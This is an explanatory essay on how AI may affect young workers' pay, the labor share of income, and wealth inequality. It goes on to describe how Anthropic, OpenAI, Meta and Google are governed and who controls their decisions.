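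AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, on top of a decline that had other causes. The evidence that it has lowered pay is weaker, because researchers using different data get different results. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, the economist Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected wages in any industry or group, though he thought evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was growing.

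### Why the studies of pay disagree

The studies measure different people's pay and compare them with different groups:

| Study | Whose pay | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | New hires in US office industries | Less exposed jobs, mostly in the same firm | 10.8% lower by 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base salaries at US firms | Less exposed occupations | Little difference |
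| Borri and colleagues | Advertised jobs at listed US companies | Less exposed companies | No decline |
| Davis | 205 US occupations | Less exposed occupations | No average link |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users | Similar workers who do not use chatbots | No effect above 2% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Workers at Danish firms that adopted AI | Firms that do not use AI | No effect |

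Starting pay can fall a lot before average pay moves much, because employers rarely cut existing employees' salaries. If starting pay drops by 10 percent and a fifth of the staff are new, average pay drops by only 2 percent. This may explain why Azar and colleagues found a smaller effect on median pay than on starting pay. It does not explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also looked at new hires, found no obvious link between exposure to AI and young people's starting salaries.

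The comparison group matters just as much. If chatbots halved what clients were willing to pay for advertising copy, copywriters would earn less whether or not they used chatbots, and comparing users with non-users would show no effect. The two Danish studies can therefore measure whether using AI changes a person's or a firm's pay, but they could miss a loss that affects a whole occupation. Borri and colleagues' comparison between companies may similarly miss a change that happens at every company, such as a fall in junior analysts' pay relative to senior managers' pay.

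Timing also explains some of the difference. Azar and colleagues estimate that starting pay in highly exposed jobs was only about 4 percent lower in 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024. AI systems improved a great deal after that, and most use of agents came later still.

National institutions may affect whether employers adjust pay or jobs. According to 凤凰网科技, Acemoglu expects AI to affect American workers more through wages than through job losses, because they change jobs often and have a weak safety net. Bonin and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, where employment fell at firms that adopted AI but wages did not. The Danish result fits Acemoglu's view, but two countries are weak evidence. In the ADP data, American employers also adjusted hiring much more than salaries, which conflicts with his prediction.

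A job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to how its pay should change. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared accounting clerks and inventory clerks over 40 years as computers changed their work. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent, and employment of inventory clerks grew by 175 percent while their wages fell by 13 percent. They argue that technology raises pay in a job when it takes over the easy tasks and lowers pay when it takes over the expert ones. If AI raises pay in some exposed occupations and lowers it in others, the average change could be near zero even though many people's pay has changed.

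### Experience counts for more, schooling for a little less

Davis's data support this explanation. For each occupation, he calculated the percentage by which experienced workers out-earned beginners. It was typically 40 percent, but ranged from under 10 percent for fast-food cooks to over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with 0.28 percentage points less wage growth in occupations where experience brought no extra pay, and about 0.2 points more where experience paid unusually well. These effects are modest, given that wage growth averaged about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend.

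One explanation is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and less good at the judgment people acquire through practice. A beginner with a degree has mostly codified knowledge, while a lawyer with ten years' experience also has judgment and may become more productive when AI makes codified knowledge easy to get.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses a US household survey from 2018 through June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. It measures how the pay associated with each year of schooling and experience changed in each group. Before ChatGPT, each additional year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterward, this return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. For four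 years of college, that would reduce the difference in pay from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

An additional year of experience became worth more for workers with less than about 18 years' experience and worth less for those with more. Its value rose by 0.26 points for someone with three years' experience and fell by 0.12 points for someone with 25. In total, a worker with 18 years' experience gained a little under 3 percent relative to a new entrant. Some of what older workers know may relate to ways of working that AI has made obsolete. Azar and colleagues also found that older people in junior positions lost the most, so it is too simple to say that AI rewards experience.

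These findings do not amount to wage polarization in the strict sense. Polarization could still happen, because customer service agents, clerks and programmers are spread across the middle and upper parts of the pay scale. But none of these studies measures the pay gaps above and below the median separately, and Azar and colleagues leave out the industries where many low-paid people work. Edlich and Slok's estimates, which should be treated with caution, show the lowest-paid losing most, the opposite of what polarization requires.

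A reversal of the old skill premium is more plausible. Azar and colleagues suggest that AI may be starting to undo the long shift in favor of educated workers, because the jobs that fell behind in their data usually require a lot of education. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a smaller return to schooling, which is consistent with this. But the change they found is small and covers only people employed in exposed occupations, and the overall college premium was already falling before AI could have had much effect. If the reversal continues, the gap between graduates and other workers would shrink while the gap between junior and senior graduates widened, and a single measure of inequality could miss both changes.

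The premium for experience might also rise because experienced workers become scarcer. People gain experience by doing junior work, so if employers keep hiring fewer beginners, they will have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. They may then have to pay those people more, unless AI has learned to do experienced workers' jobs as well.

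## Does AI shift income from workers to owners?

American workers receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. This labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau first estimated the third-quarter share at 53.0 percent, then revised it to 52.7, a new record low.

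In early 2000, workers received 63.9 percent of output (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). If they received the same share today, their average pay would be about 21 percent higher.

Most of the fall in workers' share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites a different series, in which the share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

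The Commerce Department's figure is lower still, with pay and benefits making up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported the same milestone as a share of GDP, which adds up spending instead of income and should in theory give the same total. The Commerce figure is not comparable with the Bureau's because it includes government and the rental value of homes and counts none of self-employed people's income as pay. Both figures are unusually low.

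AI could still have contributed to the latest drop, which took almost a point off the Bureau's figure in one quarter. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks it contributed little. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes the productivity gains behind the record low to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring and capital spending. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the same quarter. The AI boom may have raised profits because chip sellers book their revenue at once, while buyers spread the cost over several years. That effect would fade when the spending slowed.

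### What lowered the share before AI?

Autor and Kausik list technology, globalization, market structure, weaker unions and demographic change as the leading explanations for the fall in workers' share of income. Automation is the most direct explanation. In the earlier example of a product that takes ten tasks, workers' share fell from 80 to 70 percent when a machine took over one of their eight tasks.

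The labor share can also fall without any new machines, if customers move to companies that need few workers. Suppose one chain of stores pays 70 percent of its income in wages and a rival of the same size pays 50 percent. Their combined labor share is 60 percent. If the rival grows to three-quarters of the market, the combined share falls to 55 percent, although neither company has changed how it operates. Economists call companies like the rival "superstar firms."

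A dominant company may also raise its markup, the gap between its prices and its costs. If the clinic raised its prices by 10 percent and kept all its patients, its income would rise from $300,000 to $330,000 and its labor share would fall from 70 to 64 percent. The employees would earn the same wages but pay more for their own care at the clinic.

Housing affects some measures of capital's share more than others. Homes produce income for their owners with almost no paid work, so rising rents can raise capital's share. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the economist Matthew Rognlie excluded housing and accounted properly for depreciation and the prices of capital goods, and found that this reversed the apparent link between capital and its share of income in twentieth-century Britain and France. Housing cannot explain much of the Bureau's figure, which excludes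 owner-occupied homes.

Some of the remaining decline may come from how the labor share is measured. Part of what statisticians count as capital income only replaces worn-out equipment. If the clinic's owner spends $20,000 of her $90,000 a year replacing machines, $280,000 is left for her and the workers to live on or save, and the workers receive 75 percent of that instead of 70. Software and computer chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so as businesses use more of them, the usual labor share can fall without owners getting correspondingly richer.

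Several of these explanations could apply to AI at once. Barr sees two possible futures, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity that benefits most businesses and customers. If a few companies win, the gains would go to their owners. Daco pointed out to Roytburg that a handful of technology companies also profited first in the 1990s, and that wages rose later as cheap software spread.

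### When do more machines mean a larger share for capital?

The answer depends on how easily machines can replace people. The production function for college and high school workers also works for capital *K* and labor *L*, with *a* and *b* as their productivity and *s* as the elasticity of substitution between them. If each earns what it adds to output, the return on a unit of capital divided by the wage is (a/b)^r × (K/L)^(r − 1), where r = (s − 1)/s. Multiplying by K/L gives the ratio of their total incomes:

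capital income ÷ labor income = (aK/bL)^((s − 1)/s)

As the number of machines grows, capital's share rises if *s* is above 1, because the exponent is then positive. If *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share falls, because extra machines are of little use without people to work with them.

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, a ratio of 0.67, and effective capital per worker (*aK/bL*) then quadruples. If *s* = 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio doubles to 1.33 and capital receives 57 percent. If *s* = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio drops to 0.17 and capital receives 14 percent. The production function also gives the change in output and pay when machines have become more numerous or more productive:

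| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share | Output per worker | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | +43% | +104% |
| 1 | 40% | +74% | +74% |
| 2 | 57% | +96% | +40% |
| Infinite (machines can replace people completely) | 73% | +120% | No change |

The first three rows describe partial automation, in which people are still needed for some of the work, and the last describes full automation. Average pay rises in all of the first three, even when capital takes most of the income. With full automation, output grows fastest, but none of the growth goes to workers.

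Most studies put the elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, according to Autor and Kausik, whose own estimate for the United States is 0.92. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. If so, adding more machines should have raised labor's share slightly, and its fall must have come from something else, such as market power or machines taking over new tasks. In the formula, automating a task changes the weights on capital and labor and can reduce labor's share even when *s* is below 1. AI could reduce labor's share in this way, and might also raise *s*.

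### Can pay rise while the labor share falls?

Average pay equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker grows from 100 to 130, average pay rises from 60 to 65, or about 8 percent. Owners' income per worker rises from 40 to 65, or more than 60 percent. With the same fall in the labor share, average pay would drop if output per worker grew by less than 20 percent.

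American workers have recently faced a milder version of this situation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent while hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labor share usually raises pay. They treat each possible labor share as a different technology. Moving to a technology with a lower share reduces pay directly, because workers get a smaller part of any given output, but raises it indirectly if output rises. Pay is highest at the share where the two effects balance, and that share depends on how much capital there is per hour of work. Where capital is plentiful, a technology that relies more on it raises output more.

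They estimated that the labor share was above this point in the United States and all eleven other industrialized countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) would raise average pay by about 2.4 percent. They attribute 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

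The theory is sound, but these estimates depend heavily on how one measures capital. When *s* = 1, the formula that Autor and Kausik use simplifies to

output per hour = A × k^(1 − labor share)

where *k* is capital per hour of work and *A* is general productivity, which they hold fixed. A lower labor share raises output if *k* is above 1 and reduces it if *k* is below 1. But $200 of capital per hour is 200 when measured in dollars and 0.2 when measured in thousands of dollars. With *A* fixed, the first choice implies that a lower labor share would raise pay and the second that it would reduce it. Autor and Kausik use dollars. Without independent evidence that this is the right unit, their results are weak grounds for expecting AI to raise wages.

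Their conclusion also requires competition. They expect wages to fall along with the labor share if the cause is dominant companies raising prices or holding down pay. Average pay can also rise while many workers lose. If all workers started with the same pay, and AI raised it by 30 percent for half of them and cut it by 10 percent for the other half, average pay would rise by 10 percent.

### Who would receive the extra income?

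A shift from wages to capital would matter less if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Barr (2026) reports in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the poorest half of U.S. households hold less than 3 percent of all wealth, while the richest 10 percent hold 59 percent and the richest 0.1 percent hold 15 percent. Federal Reserve data have usually put the share of the richest 10 percent closer to two-thirds.

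Ownership of companies is more concentrated than income or wealth overall. Trammell and Patel report a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares, directly or through funds. The poorer half of the population hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An AI boom that raises company profits would do little for the value of a small house in Kansas City.

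Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied how AI could affect inequality in Britain. They combined a survey of 28,588 employees' pay and assets with a model of partial automation. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. High earners also had the most wealth and kept more of it in company shares and other risky assets with high returns.

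As in the earlier task model, AI reduces pay in exposed jobs and raises pay generally by making the economy more productive. It also increases demand for capital, which raises the return on savings because the supply of capital is limited.

Suppose a lawyer earns £100,000 and owns £500,000 of shares that return 4 percent, while a cleaner earns £20,000 and owns nothing. AI then reduces the lawyer's salary to £90,000, raises the cleaner's to £21,000 and doubles the return on shares to 8 percent. The lawyer's salary falls from 5 to 4.3 times the cleaner's, but her total income rises from £120,000 to £130,000, or from 6 to 6.2 times the cleaner's. If she saves the extra money, the difference in their wealth also grows each year.

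Rockall and colleagues found that if AI spread about as widely as earlier automation of routine work, the Gini coefficient would fall by 1.73 points for wages and rise by 7.18 points for wealth, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the same model, earlier automation raised the coefficient by 2.05 points for wages and 6.89 points for wealth. AI would therefore increase wealth inequality about as much as earlier automation did, but it would reduce wage inequality because it takes over well-paid work.

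The fall in wage inequality is less certain than the rise in wealth inequality because it depends on the assumption that AI replaces people wherever it can do their tasks. If the model is changed so that AI makes some of these workers more productive instead, high earners lose less, low earners gain less, and wage inequality may not fall at all. Wealth inequality still rises markedly. Replacing high-paid workers saves the most money, so employers adopt more AI when the model lets them choose how much to use, and wealth inequality rises further.

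Someone who looked only at pay might then conclude that AI had made Britain more equal. Wealth is probably a better guide to political influence than pay, since donors can spend what they own as well as what they earn.

### Do data centers take capital away from workers?

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) makes an argument that could hold even if AI never replaced anyone. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a large data center for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion. Such a center employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so at that rate $8.2 billion would equip more than 10,000 workers.

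The difference affects wages only if data centers replace other investment. Krugman's *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) argues that they do. The US economy is near full employment, so AI companies compete with everyone else for a limited supply of savings, and their borrowing raises interest rates. High rates discourage builders of houses and factories more than buyers of AI chips, because the chips lose their value within a few years. Since the start of 2023, investment in technology has risen as a share of GDP and other investment has fallen. In the 1990s technology boom, both rose, mostly because foreign investors supplied the extra money.

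Companies could spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital would employ roughly ten million fewer people than if it were invested elsewhere. He expects slower pay growth or even falling pay, rather than ten million more unemployed, as workers compete for jobs at businesses with less equipment and fewer new buildings. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he concludes that labor's share of income, which was already falling, will fall faster.

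The formula supports the direction of this argument. If *s* is below 1 and workers outside the AI industry have less capital to work with, capital there becomes scarce and earns a larger share of income. Whether owners as a group gain also depends on whether the data centers earn a good return, which nobody can know yet.

The figure of ten million is much less reliable. Total fixed assets include houses and roads as well as offices and factories, and a finished house provides almost no jobs. Krugman believes housing is one of the main kinds of investment that AI is crowding out. If a data center replaces $8 billion of apartments, the country loses homes and temporary construction work but few permanent jobs. The chips also wear out, so $10 trillion of spending over several years will not leave $10 trillion of capital in place.

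Building data centers supports some employment for now. According to Roytburg, a manager in the Chicago area told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without them. But the construction work ends once the data centers are built, and much of the equipment is imported. Krugman's argument is a plausible explanation for slower wage growth, and it would be more convincing if pay weakened most in the industries that lost investment.

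### What if machines could do all the work?

The evidence so far comes from an economy that still relies on human labor. In a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered what would happen if people were no longer needed for production. The essay discusses Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

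Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated capital, each machine earned less, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. Workers also became more valuable, which limited how much saving by the rich could increase inequality. Advanced AI and robots would remove this limit. If robots can operate, repair and build other robots, additional robots remain useful however few people there are, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

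Income would then be as unequal as wealth. If everyone's savings were in the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient could reach 0.95, because poorer people's savings are mostly in houses and companies would gain the most. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Even that level might not be stable. The rich could keep saving a larger part of their income, and they have access to investments that small savers do not, such as shares in private AI companies. If two families start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one earning 8 percent a year and the other 5 percent, the first will have about four times as much after 50 years. The second family could not make up the difference by working, because its work would be worth too little. Poor countries would face a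 similar problem, since they have grown quickly by combining modern equipment with cheap labor.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Unless machines replace people perfectly, the share could reach that level only if capital grew without limit. People will keep adding capital only while the return covers both depreciation and the reward they require for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year.

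The *s* = 2 case from the table shows what he means. Suppose capital initially earns a return of 15 percent a year before depreciation. The return falls as machines accumulate, but never below 6 percent. If savers require 4 percent and machines lose 5 percent of their value each year, capital stops growing once the return falls to 9 percent. By then, capital per worker is nine times its original level and capital receives two-thirds of income. If machines lose only 1 percent a year, savers need a return of just 5 percent before depreciation. The return always stays above that, so capital grows forever and labor's share approaches zero.

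Faster progress in AI makes machines better substitutes for people, which keeps returns high, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. Trammell and Patel also expect faster depreciation, but they think returns in a fully automated economy would be so high, with interest rates many times 5 percent, that capital would keep growing anyway. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast robots could produce more robots before they ran short of something else, such as land or energy.

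Albrecht is less convincing when he writes that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, however much capital there was. In the formula, a worker whom a machine can replace still adds as much to output as before, so the worker's pay stays the same while everyone else's income grows. Labor's share falls toward zero only as the number of machines grows. Workers would be worse off in absolute terms if machines became cheap enough to undercut their wages, or if the machines' use of land and energy raised the prices people pay for them.

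Another common objection is that people will keep paying humans to do jobs such as teaching, nursing or playing music, even when a machine could do them. If customers always spent a fifth of their income on such work, labor's share would stay near 20 percent however capable robots became. Trammell and Patel accept this logic for work that really needs a person, and they allow that labor's share could even rise if AI made everything else cheap. But they doubt that enough work that needs a person would remain.

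Workers could be much richer than today even if labor's share of income were small. If that share fell from 60 to 5 percent while output per worker grew a hundredfold, average pay would be about eight times higher. Workers could still own almost nothing compared with the people who owned the machines.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht thinks such a tax would hurt workers for as long as the economy still needs them, but he agrees that a rising capital share is plausible if AI makes it easy to substitute capital for labor. Even a partial rise could be enough to change the distribution of power. In the example where investment stops, average pay is 80 percent higher than at the start, but owners receive more than five times as much as before.

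## Who makes the decisions in AI companies?

A larger capital share gives owners more income without changing which owners make the decisions. Suppose a clinic has 100 shares. Its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, but only 10 percent of the profit. When new software raises the profit from $90,000 to $140,000, the founder gets $5,000 more and the investors get $45,000 more, but the investors still cannot replace the board.

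In this example, most of the cash-flow rights belong to the investors and most of the control rights to the founder. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, with *n* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, then

founder's share of the votes = nf / (nf + 1 − f)

With ten votes a share, the founder keeps a majority as long as *f* is above 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Selling new shares to raise money can end that majority. If the clinic sold 11 more ordinary shares, the founder would have 100 votes out of 201. AI companies have sold investors a great deal of stock to pay for computing power, but most of their founders have kept control because they chose share structures that protect it.

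Dual-class share structures have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, which may be why investors accept so little say.

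Higher profits can still affect control indirectly. People with the same number of votes control a richer company, and a company with plenty of its own money can expand without raising more from investors or lenders.

### Founders with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. His special shares carry ten votes each, so he needs only about 13 percent of the company's shares to have that many votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, also through ten-vote shares. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in early 2026, and SpaceX's share structure also gives him significant voting power.

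The founders of Google and Meta controlled their companies before generative AI. Google went public in 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012, both with founders holding shares that carried ten votes each. Any effect AI has on the labor share therefore cannot explain why Zuckerberg controls Meta, though AI has made his control more important to everyone else.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

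Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a more complicated arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
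| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake, which would leave them with 2 percent of the profits. If they relied on ten-vote shares, as the clinic's founder does, they would then have about 17 percent of the votes. The single Class F share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes however much stock they give away or the company sells.

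The founders must vote that share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

At Anthropic, the general vote elects only three directors. The Trust, which has five trustee positions and no financial interest in the company, controls the other four seats. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It created the Trust because this legal form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The Trust isn't accountable to the public either, because trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on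 the character of those individuals".

The trustees can choose most of the directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company or replace directors, and the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that executives must leave such a decision to the board.

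An empty board seat can weaken the Trust further. In early October, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so his side would have won if the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three.

In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees supported them. That would give employees a formal influence that staff at most companies lack, but only when the founders and trustees disagree.

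### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives a nonprofit much more power on paper. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors 47 percent. The Foundation could sell all its shares and still control the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

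Other shareholders have some power to resist. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critical assessment by a campaign group, notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors. Without the Foundation's support, other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in a year. That is too few to take control of the board quickly, but perhaps enough to make directors wary of decisions that would cost investors a lot of money.

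Under OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's risk limits. This is more power than Anthropic's trustees have over any single model. However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. The exceptions include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

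Money may influence the Foundation too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's holding at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. OpenAI promised the Foundation significant extra equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. Anthropic's Trust doesn't have this conflict because it has no claim on Anthropic's profits.

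A stock market listing could increase the pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and added the heads of two banks to its boards the next month. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure put off investors, he would not be surprised to see the company ask state officials to loosen the 2025 agreement.

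| Company | Who chooses the board | Their share of the profits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | 26% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The Trust has none; the founders have about 10% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 13% |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | A minority |

### What suppliers can demand

After Anthropic's initial public offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both own much more than any founder, but neither has a general vote, so owning more of Anthropic does not seem to mean having more control over it.

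But large suppliers can have influence without votes, because Anthropic depends on them for computing power. Zinner describes contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries release more money, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers to finance some of the payments. It has also owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock since November. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to change what Anthropic builds.

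Anthropic's spending commitments limit management's choices. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than the coming year's bill. The company can pay that bill because it kept about $117 billion from the share sales. In the longer term, though, it needs fast growth to meet its commitments, and a long pause in releasing models would be very expensive regardless of who controlled the votes.

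OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lost its exclusive right to provide cloud computing. The change gave OpenAI more suppliers to choose from, but it still cannot withhold its technology from Microsoft, even if its models reach human-level ability.

### Can anyone else afford to compete?

These arrangements would matter less if many companies could build equally good models. Carvalho warns that AI could make ownership extremely concentrated if the best systems keep requiring huge investment and private knowledge, but much less concentrated if competitors can catch up cheaply.

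Competitors catch up with the leading AI companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best test of this. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. A business that dislikes Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules can therefore run a slightly less advanced model on its own terms.

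The cost of matching an existing model also falls quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $640 million three months later, $170 million after a year and $28 million after two. The early savings are too small to let a newcomer keep up with the leaders. Many more organizations could eventually afford to build what was once the best model, but the leaders would have used the same improvements to build a better one. These figures exclude failed experiments and the cost of serving customers.

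Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had recently improved models more than extra computing power had, but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Moonshot's situation supports this, as the company reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if new US rules cut it off completely from the advanced chips it uses in overseas data centers.

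Open-weight models spread control over how people use AI more than control over what developers build next. Moonshot and Amazon chose to release their weights, and either could stop doing so. Alibaba, a Chinese developer of open models, withheld the weights of its newest flagship model in November. Computing power is so expensive that perhaps a dozen organizations can work near the frontier. That is enough for real competition, but most people can only choose among products and have no say over the research.

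### Staff who can leave

Computing power is of little use without people who know how to train models with it, and those people are scarce. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after Deitke turned down half that amount. Few employees earn anything like this, but the offer shows how little power even a very rich employer has to set the pay of someone all its competitors want.

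OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much influence scarce workers can have over a company's decisions. The nonprofit board, which had complete legal control of the company, dismissed CEO Sam Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors behind it left the board.

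The employees had no votes, but they won because the board would otherwise have controlled an almost empty company. Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the data centers to continue their work. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker if no other company with enough computing power had wanted them. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the employees' letter was only part of the reason he came back.

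In a Harvard paper that Gioino summarizes, Fried and Idan Reiter see the episode as a warning about giving control to people without a financial stake. They compare it with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, its independent directors announced that they would not renew the license of the Israeli company that sold its ice cream in Israel, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. In both cases, the people who used their power ended up further from their goal. Fried thinks Anthropic's Trust will be more cautious because investors could abolish it. That could protect the company from reckless trustees, but it also makes the Trust a weaker check when safety and profit conflict.

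OpenAI's board may not have been defending safety when it dismissed Sam Altman. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Whatever the board's motive, staff used their power to get Altman reinstated, so the episode is not an example of employees restraining management.

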